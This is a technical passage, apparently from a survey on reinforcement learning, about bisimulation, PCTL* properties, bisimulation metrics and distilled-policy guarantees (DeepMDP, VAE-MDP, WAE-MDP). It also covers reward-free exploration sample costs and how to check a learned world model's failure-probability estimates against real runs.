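The rows differ, but both states move to nominal with probability 0.1, to some degraded state with probability 0.8 and to failed with probability 0.1. So they can share a group, and a model with three states is enough. If the worn valve failed with probability 0.11, we would have to split the group. We might then have to split other groups, because their members may lead to the two worn states with different probabilities.

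### Every formula in a logic

Engineers can write safety properties in PCTL*, a logic for the probabilities of events over time. Here are two formulas:

$$P_{\le 0.01}\big[F^{\le 100}\,\text{failed}\big],\qquad P_{\ge 0.99}\big[G(\text{alarm}\Rightarrow F\,\text{stopped})\big].$$

$F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "always". The failure formula is true in a state if the probability of failing within 100 steps is at most 1%. The alarm formula is true if, with probability at least 99%, a stop eventually follows every alarm. A smaller logic, PCTL, includes the failure formula but not the alarm formula, because PCTL requires a separate probability for each $F$ or $G$.

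Classical theory shows that bisimilar states satisfy exactly the same PCTL* formulas. The argument is short when the policy is fixed. States in a group have the same labels and the same chance of moving to each group, so every sequence of groups, and therefore every sequence of labels, is equally likely from each of them. Whether the formula inside the brackets holds depends only on the sequence of labels. If one formula contains another, we start with the innermost one. It holds in either all or none of the states in a group, so we can treat it as an extra label and repeat the argument.

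A bisimilar model gets the whole distribution of label sequences right, so it also gets right any risk measure of a loss that depends only on the labels. If the labels record how bad each failure is, the model gives the correct probability of rare catastrophic failures as well as the correct average loss.

Jiang notes that if a bisimulation model also matches the rewards, it recovers the optimal policy and correctly evaluates any policy whose actions depend only on the group. This guarantee doesn't cover a policy that treats a worn pump differently from a worn valve.

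For a fixed policy, the converse also holds. As *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) explains, any two states that are not bisimilar differ on some PCTL formula, so a coarser grouping would get some formula wrong. When the choice of actions is still open, bisimulation is slightly finer than necessary, because it separates some states that satisfy the same formulas. The truth of a formula then depends on the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve. *Bisimulations and Logical Characterizations on Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives an example in which one state has an extra action with intermediate probabilities, which breaks the bisimulation but doesn't change the truth of any formula.

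All of this depends on the labels. *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability* (2015) defines bisimulation relative to a chosen subset of them, so a bisimilar model may lose any fact outside that subset. If nobody labels coolant leaks, and leaks don't affect anything that has a label, a perfectly bisimilar model can merge leaking and dry machines. Adding the label later may mean splitting those groups, and the old model won't contain the information to do it.

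### Equal values without bisimulation

The start-up machine shows how much weaker value equivalence is than bisimilarity. The real machine moves from start-up to nominal, degraded or failed with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), while one of the value-equivalent models predicts (0.4, 0.6, 0). To compare the two start-up states, we treat them as states of one larger system. Both have a 30% chance of eventual failure. But the formula "the chance of failing at the next step is at least 10%" is true for the real machine and false for the model, so the two states are not bisimilar.

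Bisimulation amounts to matching the expected next-step value of *every* function that is constant on each group, for every action. If every group contains only one state, only the true model meets this condition. With larger groups, the model doesn't have to distinguish between states in the same group.

### Measuring how far apart two states are

Exact bisimulation is very fragile, because a difference of one in a billion in a single probability is enough to break it. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the label-based version is

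$$d(s_1,s_2)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the labels differ,}\\[2pt]\gamma\,W_d\big(P_\pi(\cdot\mid s_1),P_\pi(\cdot\mid s_2)\big)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, with $d$ as the distance between states. The definition is circular but has exactly one solution, which we can find by starting from zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. It also bounds the difference between two states' discounted failure scores, and between their discounted probabilities of many other events that the labels describe.

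The distance between the two start-up states is $0.99\times0.4=0.396$. They are equally likely to fail eventually, but one is 40 percentage points more likely to be degraded after one step.

Small differences can build up. Suppose one machine fails with probability 0.1% at each step and another with probability 0.2%. Their distance satisfies $d=0.99\,(0.998\,d+0.001)$, so $d\approx0.083$. The actual difference in their discounted failure scores is 0.075, so the metric overestimates it only slightly here.

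A metric for a fixed policy covers many properties, but only under that policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when the policy changes. An agent reaches one state on 90% of runs and another on 10%. Its policy almost always chooses an action that works equally well in both, so an encoder can merge them with hardly any error. But a second action earns 2 in the common state and loses 20 in the rare one. If the agent discovers the gain and switches to that action while the states are still merged, its average return becomes −0.2.

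### Replacing the distance with two losses

Nobody can compute a bisimulation metric exactly for a robot with continuous states and unknown dynamics. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, instead train an encoder $\phi$ and a latent model on two losses:

$$L_R=\mathbb E\big|R(s,a)-\hat R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb E\,W\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big).$$

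Here $\phi P$ is the distribution of the real next state after encoding. If both expectations run over the states and actions that a policy visits, the model's average error in the value of an action under that policy is at most

$$\frac{L_R+\gamma K L_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ limits how quickly the model's values change with distance in the latent space. This resembles the bound from the simulation lemma, with an added error in the rewards.

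A further bound applies to two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that the encoder maps to the same latent state. Their true values differ by at most the same fraction multiplied by $1/\xi(s_1)+1/\xi(s_2)$, where $\xi(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$. If the policy visits one of them once in a million steps, the multiplier is over a million, so the bound can't rule out that the encoder has merged a rare dangerous state with a safe one. In a continuous space, single states usually have probability zero, and the bound is then undefined.

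Adding the two losses to an existing learner greatly improved its Atari scores. This is evidence that the latent states help the learner earn reward, but not that a DeepMDP estimates failure probabilities well.

### Checking a distilled policy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, extended these bounds to labels and used them to check trained controllers. Their method, the VAE-MDP, has four steps:

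1. Run the trained policy and record its transitions.
2. Train an encoder that turns each state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, along with a transition model over these strings and a "distilled" policy that imitates the original one.
3. Run the distilled policy in the real environment to estimate the two losses.
4. Give the latent model to a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities in logical formulas.

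The theory makes three assumptions. First, the system settles into one long-run pattern of visits to its states, as it does in any task that restarts after each episode. Second, rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Third, the encoder never merges states with different labels, so the method reserves some of the bits for the labels.

With a finite latent space, $L_P$ is the average total variation between the real and predicted next latent states. The average error in a discounted failure score is then at most

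$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ this is $99L_P$, so a guarantee of 0.01 requires a loss of about 0.0001.

Measuring $L_P$ directly would require many samples from the same real state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on it, the average of $1-\hat P(\text{observed next latent state})$ over $T$ steps. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of that upper bound with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

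$$T\ge\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.005$, as in their experiments, this takes about 33,000 steps. Knowing the final bound to within 0.01 would take over 300 million steps because of the factor of 99. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Successive steps of a run are usually correlated, so the real requirement may be higher.

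The estimate also counts genuine randomness as error. A perfect model of the start-up machine gives the three possible outcomes their true probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its true loss is zero, but its estimated loss at start-up is $1-(0.6^2+0.2^2+0.2^2)=0.56$, however much data is used.

In five standard control tasks, the estimated losses were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper calls these values upper bounds on the bisimulation distance, but its own label-based bound multiplies them by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

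### A better training loss, with the same problem

Training a VAE-MDP uses KL divergence as a stand-in for the losses in the bounds. It is also prone to collapse. On cart-pole, the latent space shrank to two states unless training gave extra weight to transitions from rarely used latent states. The method also predicted the bits independently, so it could predict combinations that never occur, just as a model that treats a robot's two coordinates as independent can.

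In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) dealt with all three problems. Their new objective contains the two losses themselves, plus a term that keeps the states visited by the distilled policy close to those visited by the original. The model also predicts each bit given the previous ones. Distillation was up to ten times faster, and the distilled policies recovered the original performance. For each task, they selected one model and used it to compute a discounted time-to-failure score.

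| Task | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Error bound for the failure score | Failure score in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Mountain Car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.9 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Each error bound is a loss multiplied by 99, and the results are all too large to guarantee anything about failure scores, which can't exceed 1. The models may be much better than the bounds suggest, because the estimated losses include genuine randomness. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward in the model with the real one. The difference was 0.04 in Lunar Lander and between 2.2 and 4.3 in the other tasks. This is some evidence that the models behave like the real systems, but it doesn't test the failure scores.

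The guarantees also apply only to the distilled policy, so an engineer relying on them must deploy it instead of the original. Distillation was difficult for policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

*Deep SPI* extends the approach to new policies, as long as they stay close to the behaviour policy. Let $D$ be the largest ratio between an action's new and old probabilities in any state. If $D<1/\gamma$ and the latent model is smooth enough, the model's error in the new policy's return is at most

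$$\text{average episode length}\times\frac{L_R/\gamma+K L_P}{1/D-\gamma},$$

with the losses measured on the old policy's data. With $\gamma=0.99$, the condition allows no action to become more than about 1% more likely than before. A controller that brakes hard on 1% of steps could increase this to about 1.01%, which is of little use to someone designing a new emergency response. Even with $D=1.005$ and episodes of 100 steps, the bound multiplies the losses by almost 20,000.

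Delgrange and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this theory. In a small maze where the agent saw only pixels, a standard learner treated two cells that needed different actions as the same and scored about 4.8, while their algorithm distinguished the cells and scored about 8. Their algorithm also beat the standard learner and a DeepMDP version of it on 57 Atari games with added randomness. But it discourages large policy changes without forbidding them, so these runs may not have met the theorem's condition.

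### When the encoder chooses its own target

The most direct way to learn a bisimulation is to predict the encoding of the next state, as a consistency loss does, but the encoder can collapse because it produces both the input and the target. Requiring the latent state to predict rewards or labels prevents complete collapse, but Jiang shows that a subtler problem remains when the environment is random.

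Suppose a new part is equally likely to turn out cracked or sound, and a camera image shows which. A cracked part then fails with probability 10% and a sound one with probability 1%. The only label is "failed". We train by maximum likelihood and compare an encoder that records whether the part is cracked with one that ignores it.

| | Records the crack | Ignores the crack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for predicting the part's condition | 0.693 | 0 |
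| Loss for predicting failure | 0.191 | 0.213 |
| Total loss | 0.884 | 0.213 |
| Predicted failure, cracked part | 10% | 5.5% |
| Predicted failure, sound part | 1% | 5.5% |

The encoder that records the crack gives a perfect bisimulation. However, its loss is four times that of the other encoder because it has to predict a coin flip that the other leaves out, and unlimited data wouldn't remove this difference.

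We want to minimise the excess loss, which is what remains after we subtract the loss caused by the target's unavoidable randomness. It is zero for the encoder that records the crack and 0.022 for the one that ignores it. But we don't know how random the target is, and its randomness changes with the encoder, so a high loss can mean either a bad model or a good model of something random. If the latent dynamics are deterministic, there is no such randomness and the simple loss probably works.

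In theory, the loss $L_P$ doesn't have this flaw, because it compares whole distributions and is zero for a perfect bisimulation. But it has the flaw when we estimate it from a single next state, as in the start-up example.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) directly targets the excess, measured as the information that the history carries about the next latent state and the reward beyond what the current latent state carries. The model is trained alongside a second network, called an adversary. The paper proves that the global optimum is a bisimulation if the candidate encoders and models include an exact one. However, training may not reach that optimum, and the gradient is exact only when the adversary is optimal. The bisimulation also covers only rewards, so the encoder may drop a hazard that never affects them.

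Some visual models drop the reward as well. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) keeps only the part of the metric that compares transitions, which suits models trained on recordings without rewards. With no rewards or labels, however, the metric's equation has a trivial solution in which every distance is zero. Another part of the training has to keep the states distinct, and that part determines which safety facts the model preserves.

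### Competent agents must know the transitions

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

Their environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state. It receives a goal, such as "reach state A, then state B", or a choice between two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

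$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot that will press a button 100 times must choose beforehand between two goals: the light comes on at most $k$ times, or it comes on more than $k$ times. If the light comes on with probability 0.3, a competent robot will switch from "more" to "at most" near $k = 30$ as $k$ increases. We can therefore estimate the probability from the robot's choices at different values of $k$, without inspecting its internal workings.

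With $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error for $p=0.3$ is at most 0.069. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may behave as if the transition never happens. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of that probability would take goals about 220,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, need not learn rare transitions. They also propose extracting models from capable agents to check the safety of plans, but the theorem guarantees least about the rare transitions that matter most for accidents.

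An agent that pursues only immediate goals, which the next state must satisfy, need not have learned the transition probabilities at all. For such goals, the paper constructs an optimal policy that is compatible with any value of a transition probability, so that value can't be inferred from the policy's choices. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single long-term goal. A robot trained only to make deliveries may fail completely at "reach the depot without breaking the vase", so its skill at deliveries doesn't imply that it can predict broken vases.

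The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also requires a fully observed environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of the state.

To apply the error bound, an evaluator needs to know $\delta$, which compares the agent with the best possible policy and is hard to measure without a good model of the environment. But the method may tolerate some incompetence. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

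## How much data does each further property need, and how can a finished model be checked for it?

Bisimulation covers every property that the labels can express, but an engineer who can list the properties beforehand needs far less data. The difference already shows up in a single state and action. Suppose the action can lead to 10,000 different next states and we have recorded 1,000 transitions. We want the expected value of a function $f$ between 0 and 1, such as the failure probability from the next state, and we estimate it by averaging $f$ over the observed next states. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate from $n$ independent transitions is off by at most

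$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$) and $n=1{,}000$ this is 0.043. The number of possible next states doesn't matter.

### One function, a million functions, or all of them

For $N$ functions, we can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them (a union bound), which replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2N/\delta)$. For a million functions, the error is at most 0.094 for all of them at once.

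To guarantee accuracy for every function with values between 0 and 1, we have to bound the total variation distance between the true and estimated rows of transition probabilities. That distance is the largest error in the probability of any event, meaning any set of next states, and 10,000 states give $2^{10{,}000}$ events. The union bound over these events is 1.86, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. Petrik and Russell (2019) give the standard version of this bound in *Beyond Confidence Regions* and credit it to Weissman and colleagues. That version sums the absolute differences between the two rows, so the bound doubles to 3.7 and the largest possible distance doubles to 2.

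| What the estimate has to be right about | Error bound from 1,000 transitions | Transitions needed for a bound of 0.043 |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 0.043 | 1,000 |
| All functions that rank the states in one known order | 0.080 | 3,500 |
| A million functions | 0.094 | 4,700 |
| Every function | 1.86 (no information) | 1.9 million |

The second row adapts another result of Petrik and Russell. If we know how the states rank from worst to best, only 10,000 events matter ("one of the $k$ worst states", for each $k$), so 10,000 replaces $2^{10{,}000}$.

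The bound for every function is loose, but 1,000 transitions can still be far too few to estimate a row accurately. If all 10,000 next states are equally likely, 1,000 transitions can reach at most a tenth of them. The estimated row gives the others a probability of zero, so its total variation distance from the true row is at least 0.9.

### Why the functions have to come before the data

The same example shows what goes wrong if we choose the function after seeing the data. Let $f$ be 1 for every state absent from the data and 0 for the rest. Its average over the data is 0, but its true average is at least 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, because the data determined the function. A planner that picks the controller with the lowest predicted risk has a milder version of this problem.

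A function can be fixed in advance without anyone knowing it. Once we have named a controller and a property, the true failure probability from each state is a fixed function, even though we have yet to estimate it. The version of the simulation lemma that uses true value functions then turns the one-step errors into an error for the property. A table of raw transition counts can therefore serve a million pre-declared pairs of controller and property, at the modest extra cost in the table above. (A property with a deadline needs one function for each remaining number of steps, which makes the logarithm slightly larger.)

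A model compressed to fit one value may get other properties wrong, however much data it is trained on. Suppose we record 1,000 start-ups of the machine from earlier sections and find 600 nominal, 200 degraded and 200 failed. The counts give the chance of immediate failure as 0.2, to within 0.043. A model trained only on eventual failure may still give that chance as zero, and training it on a billion more start-ups wouldn't correct the error. So it's worth keeping the transition log after training. But if somebody thinks of a new property because of something in the log, they need fresh data to test it. Setting aside half of the 1,000 transitions for such tests raises the error bound for one function from 0.043 to 0.061.

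These figures are for a single row. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, extending the bound for one function to every row raises it only to 0.087, but requires 1,000 transitions from each of the 100,000 state-action pairs. Some of those states may be very hard to reach.

### Exploring for one reward or for every reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how many runs it takes to collect such data before anyone has chosen a reward. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in a run, and $\epsilon$ the acceptable loss compared with the best policy. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1.

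| Goal | Runs needed, ignoring constants and most logarithms |
|---|---|
| A good policy for one known reward | $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Good policies for $N$ rewards | $SAH^3\log N/\epsilon^2$ is enough |
| A good policy for any reward | At least $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$; Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs $S^2AH^5/\epsilon^2$ |

Preparing for every reward therefore takes about $S$ times as much data as preparing for one, because each of the $SA$ rows has $S$ unknown probabilities. The middle rate, which *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes to Zhang and colleagues, grows only with the logarithm of $N$, as in the union bound. For a million rewards that logarithm is about 14, while the factor $S$ in our example is 10,000.

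For each state and step, Jin and colleagues' algorithm learns policies with reaching that state at that step as the only goal. It then runs these policies at random, builds a table of transition frequencies from the resulting data, and uses the table to plan for any given reward. The guarantee holds even if someone chooses each new reward after seeing the results for earlier ones. The extra factor of $S$ in the data requirement makes this possible despite the warning about choosing functions after seeing the data.

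The algorithm ignores states that every policy reaches with probability less than $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and each is worth at most $H$, so the ignored ones together contribute at most $\epsilon/2$ to any policy's value. That is acceptable for earning reward, but for safety $\epsilon$ has to be smaller than the failure probability in question, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many runs.

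The theorem guarantees good policies, which isn't quite enough for a safety claim. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) is closer to what an evaluator wants, because it is designed to reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward.

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) uses the same idea to compare planning with imitation. When many tasks share the same dynamics and have known rewards, the planner's loss on each task shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ training runs, however many tasks there are, whereas an imitator has to divide its demonstrations among the tasks. The planner loses this advantage if it must also learn each task's reward separately. Likewise, in safety, one set of transition data can be used for many definitions of failure, provided someone can recognise each kind of failure when it happens.

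### Fitting a few parameters to values

The number of states matters much less if we already know the general form of the dynamics. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studies mixtures $P=\theta_1P_1+\cdots+\theta_dP_d$ of $d$ known models with unknown weights. After each run, the algorithm keeps the weights that predict the value of the observed next states well, using the value estimates it had at the time. It then plans with the most optimistic model it has kept, which encourages exploration.

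The result bounds regret, the total reward lost over $T$ steps compared with following the best policy from the start. The regret is at most about $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, so the algorithm eventually finds a good policy even though it trains on value estimates that are still wrong. No algorithm can do better than about $\sqrt{HdT}$ in the worst case, and neither bound depends on the number of states. But when simple random exploration replaced the algorithm's own exploration method, value-targeted regression did worse in the experiments than ordinary model fitting.

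This guarantee covers only the reward that supplied the values. Suppose the start-up machine is a mixture of the rows $(0.7,\,0,\,0.3)$ and $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$. The true weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which give $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.2)$. Both rows have the same expected probability of eventual failure, 0.3, so regression on that function alone can't determine the weights, even though only one number is free.

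Adding immediate failure as a second target fixes this. The two rows differ by 0.3 on this target, so an error of 0.043 in its average causes an error of at most 0.14 in the first weight, and more data will shrink that error further. Ayoub and colleagues say their proofs can accommodate extra targets, and they think it quite plausible that some mix of value targets and ordinary model fitting would work better than either alone.

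Preparing for every reward also takes less data with so few parameters. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives an algorithm for these mixtures that needs about $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ runs, and proves that at least $H^2d/\epsilon^2$ are necessary. Both results assume that some mixture of the known models is exactly right.

### Uncertainty sets shaped to one value function

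A cautious planner considers a set of plausible rows and assumes the worst one, rather than relying on a single estimate. The set is usually a confidence region, which contains the true row with, say, 95% probability. Petrik and Russell point out that this is more than the planner needs. To give a lower bound on a policy's return, the set only has to contain *some* row that is at least as bad as the true one for the value function in use.

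The RSVF method starts with a small list of value functions. It calculates a cautious lower limit on each function's expected value, using a probability distribution over possible rows given the data and a prior. It then builds the smallest set that reaches all of these limits and plans against it. If the resulting value function isn't covered, RSVF adds it to the list and repeats. The loop may never end, in which case the planner can fall back on ordinary regions.

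One test used 200 simulated datasets of a single transition to one of five states, worth 1 to 5 points, and the bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time. The bounds from confidence regions never failed, so they were more cautious than necessary. RSVF's bounds were tighter and failed 5% of the time, as intended. RSVF's bounds were also tighter on two complete planning problems, but they never failed on those, so they could still be tighter.

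The poster version, Russel and Petrik's *Beyond Confidence Regions*, has a smaller example in which the true value of a state is 6.3. An 80% region for the whole row guarantees only 2.1, while a set shaped to the value function guarantees 5.8. The 5.8 seems too high, because the distribution printed on the poster gives about 5.1, but that is still much higher than 2.1.

However, the shaped set may not contain the true row. With 1,000 start-ups of our machine, a reasonable 95% upper limit on the probability of eventual failure is 0.321. The row $(0.358,\,0.642,\,0)$ reaches this limit exactly, so a set containing only this row is valid for this one function. But the same set gives a worst-case probability of immediate failure of zero, when the true probability is 0.2. A confidence region for the whole row would be wider, but it could also be used to bound the probability of immediate failure.

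### Checking a finished model

None of these rates helps an engineer who receives a trained model and has a new question. The simulation lemma does, because it expresses the model's error on any property through quantities that we can measure. The linear-program interval shows how wrong a value-fitted model could be. To find out how wrong it is, we need real transitions that played no part in training or choosing the model:

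1. Fix the model, the controller, the property and the deadline $H$.
2. Compute the new property's value functions in the model. For a failure probability these are $\hat F_h(s)$, the model's probability of failing within $h$ steps.
3. Run the controller on the real system. After step $t$, compare the value that the model expected at the next state with the value of the state that really came next:

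$$g_t=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\hat F_{H-t-1}(s')-\hat F_{H-t-1}(s_{t+1}).$$

4. Add up the gaps in each run, stopping at the first failure, and average the totals over all runs.

The expected total equals the model's error, $\hat F_H(s_0)-F_H(s_0)$. Subtracting the measured average from the model's prediction therefore gives a corrected estimate. *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) suggests using a similar gap to track how well a model is learning.

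We should average the gaps with their signs, because squaring them first would make even a perfect model of a random system seem wrong. If we use the same runs to choose among 1,000 candidate models, the bound has to cover 1,000 functions at once, which raises it from 0.043 to 0.073 for 1,000 runs.

For example, the earlier model of the start-up machine is right about eventual failure in every state but predicts only a 1.1% chance of failure within 20 steps. The average gap is zero at every step in the check for eventual failure, but nonzero at one or more steps in the check for failure within 20 steps.

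At start-up, the model predicts an average $\hat F_{19}$ of 0.011 at the next state. But a fifth of the runs fail immediately and score 1, and another fifth reach the degraded state, which the model scores at 0.019. The real average is therefore 0.204, and the gap is −0.193. Later steps in the degraded state bring the total gap to −0.287. The corrected estimate is $0.011+0.287=0.299$ after rounding, which is the true probability. With 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.043 either way, which is small enough for the check to detect the model's error.

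If the new controller doesn't act at random, however, this check gives the same answer on complete runs as counting failures, with the same uncertainty. The model's expected value at the next state is then its failure probability for the current state, $\hat F_{H-t}(s_t)$. When the gaps are added along a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the original prediction minus 1 if the run failed, or minus 0 if it didn't.

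The step-by-step version also shows where the error is and lets us test different parts of a run separately. Suppose a machine overheats on 1 run in 100 and then breaks on 1 overheating in 100. Measuring the overall probability of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% takes about a million complete runs. If we can overheat the machine deliberately on a test bench, about 20,000 trials of each stage give the same precision. This works only if an overheated machine on the bench behaves like one that overheated in normal use, that is, if the state includes everything that matters.

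### What the check can miss

The runs have to come from the new controller, or at least cover what it does. If the old controller's data meet Jiang's coverage condition, we can weight each gap by how much more often the new controller visits that state and action. But a few heavily weighted transitions may then dominate the average, and the weights are hard to estimate. If the new controller reaches states without any data on at most 2% of runs, whatever happens afterwards can change the failure probability by at most 2 percentage points. We need evidence for that 2% from outside the model, because the model could be wrong about it too.

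Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many runs, however good the model is. If the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 1 in 1,000. A model can reduce the number of runs only by dividing the problem into steps that occur more often and that we can test separately.

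In a latent model, the check also has to encode each real observation and apply the model's value function to the result. The MuZero experiments showed that encoded and predicted states can lie far apart, so a large gap may come from the value function rather than the dynamics. A small gap can also be misleading. If the encoder drops all information about coolant leaks, the model may give every encoded state a leak score of zero. The predicted score and the score for the real observation are then both zero, so the check finds no gap even during a leak. The check therefore has to use a real record of each leak instead of the model's score.

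If 5% of machines leak, a model that gives every machine a 5% chance of leaking will pass a check of its average prediction, even though it can't tell a leaking machine from a dry one. Sorting the held-out runs by a leak sensor's readings would reveal this, and the fix is to train a new encoder.

### Declaring what a model is for

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed that developers publish the "decision contract" mentioned earlier with every model intended for decisions. The contract specifies the tasks and how to score them, the class of policies, the available actions, the time horizon and the intended use, such as safety testing. It also includes the variables that matter for judging outcomes, such as contacts or safety conditions, and how the model reports its uncertainty.

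They pair the declaration with tests on four groups of policies: those that produced the training data, a fixed set ranging from weak to strong, some that behave differently from the data, and some optimised inside the model. For the last group, where a choice made after seeing the model does the most harm, they measure the exploitability gap, which is the return the model predicts for a policy minus the return the policy actually earns. Yu and colleagues looked at about forty papers that use world models for decisions. Essentially none reported this gap, and about a dozen checked whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly.

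The declaration also helps statistically if developers write it before collecting the test data. The union bound requires a dated list of policies and outcomes, and even a million entries would need only a manageable amount of test data. The declaration would also have made the misuse in our example visible, since a contract for "eventual failure under the current policy" doesn't cover failure within 20 steps.

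The proposal is still too loose to support safety claims. The contract doesn't require a maximum error or a confidence level for each outcome. One of the proposed measures averages the value error over policies, so a model that is wrong by 10 percentage points about one policy in ten, and right about the rest, has an average error of only 1 point. The example thresholds for a robot working at a table allow an average calibration error of up to 0.15 in the probability of success. The proposal describes these numbers as illustrative, and states that safety needs worst-case evaluation and that latent models need special treatment. To support a claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, the contract would have to list the exact definition of failure, the deadline, the measured gap, its margin of error and the number of real runs used to measure it.
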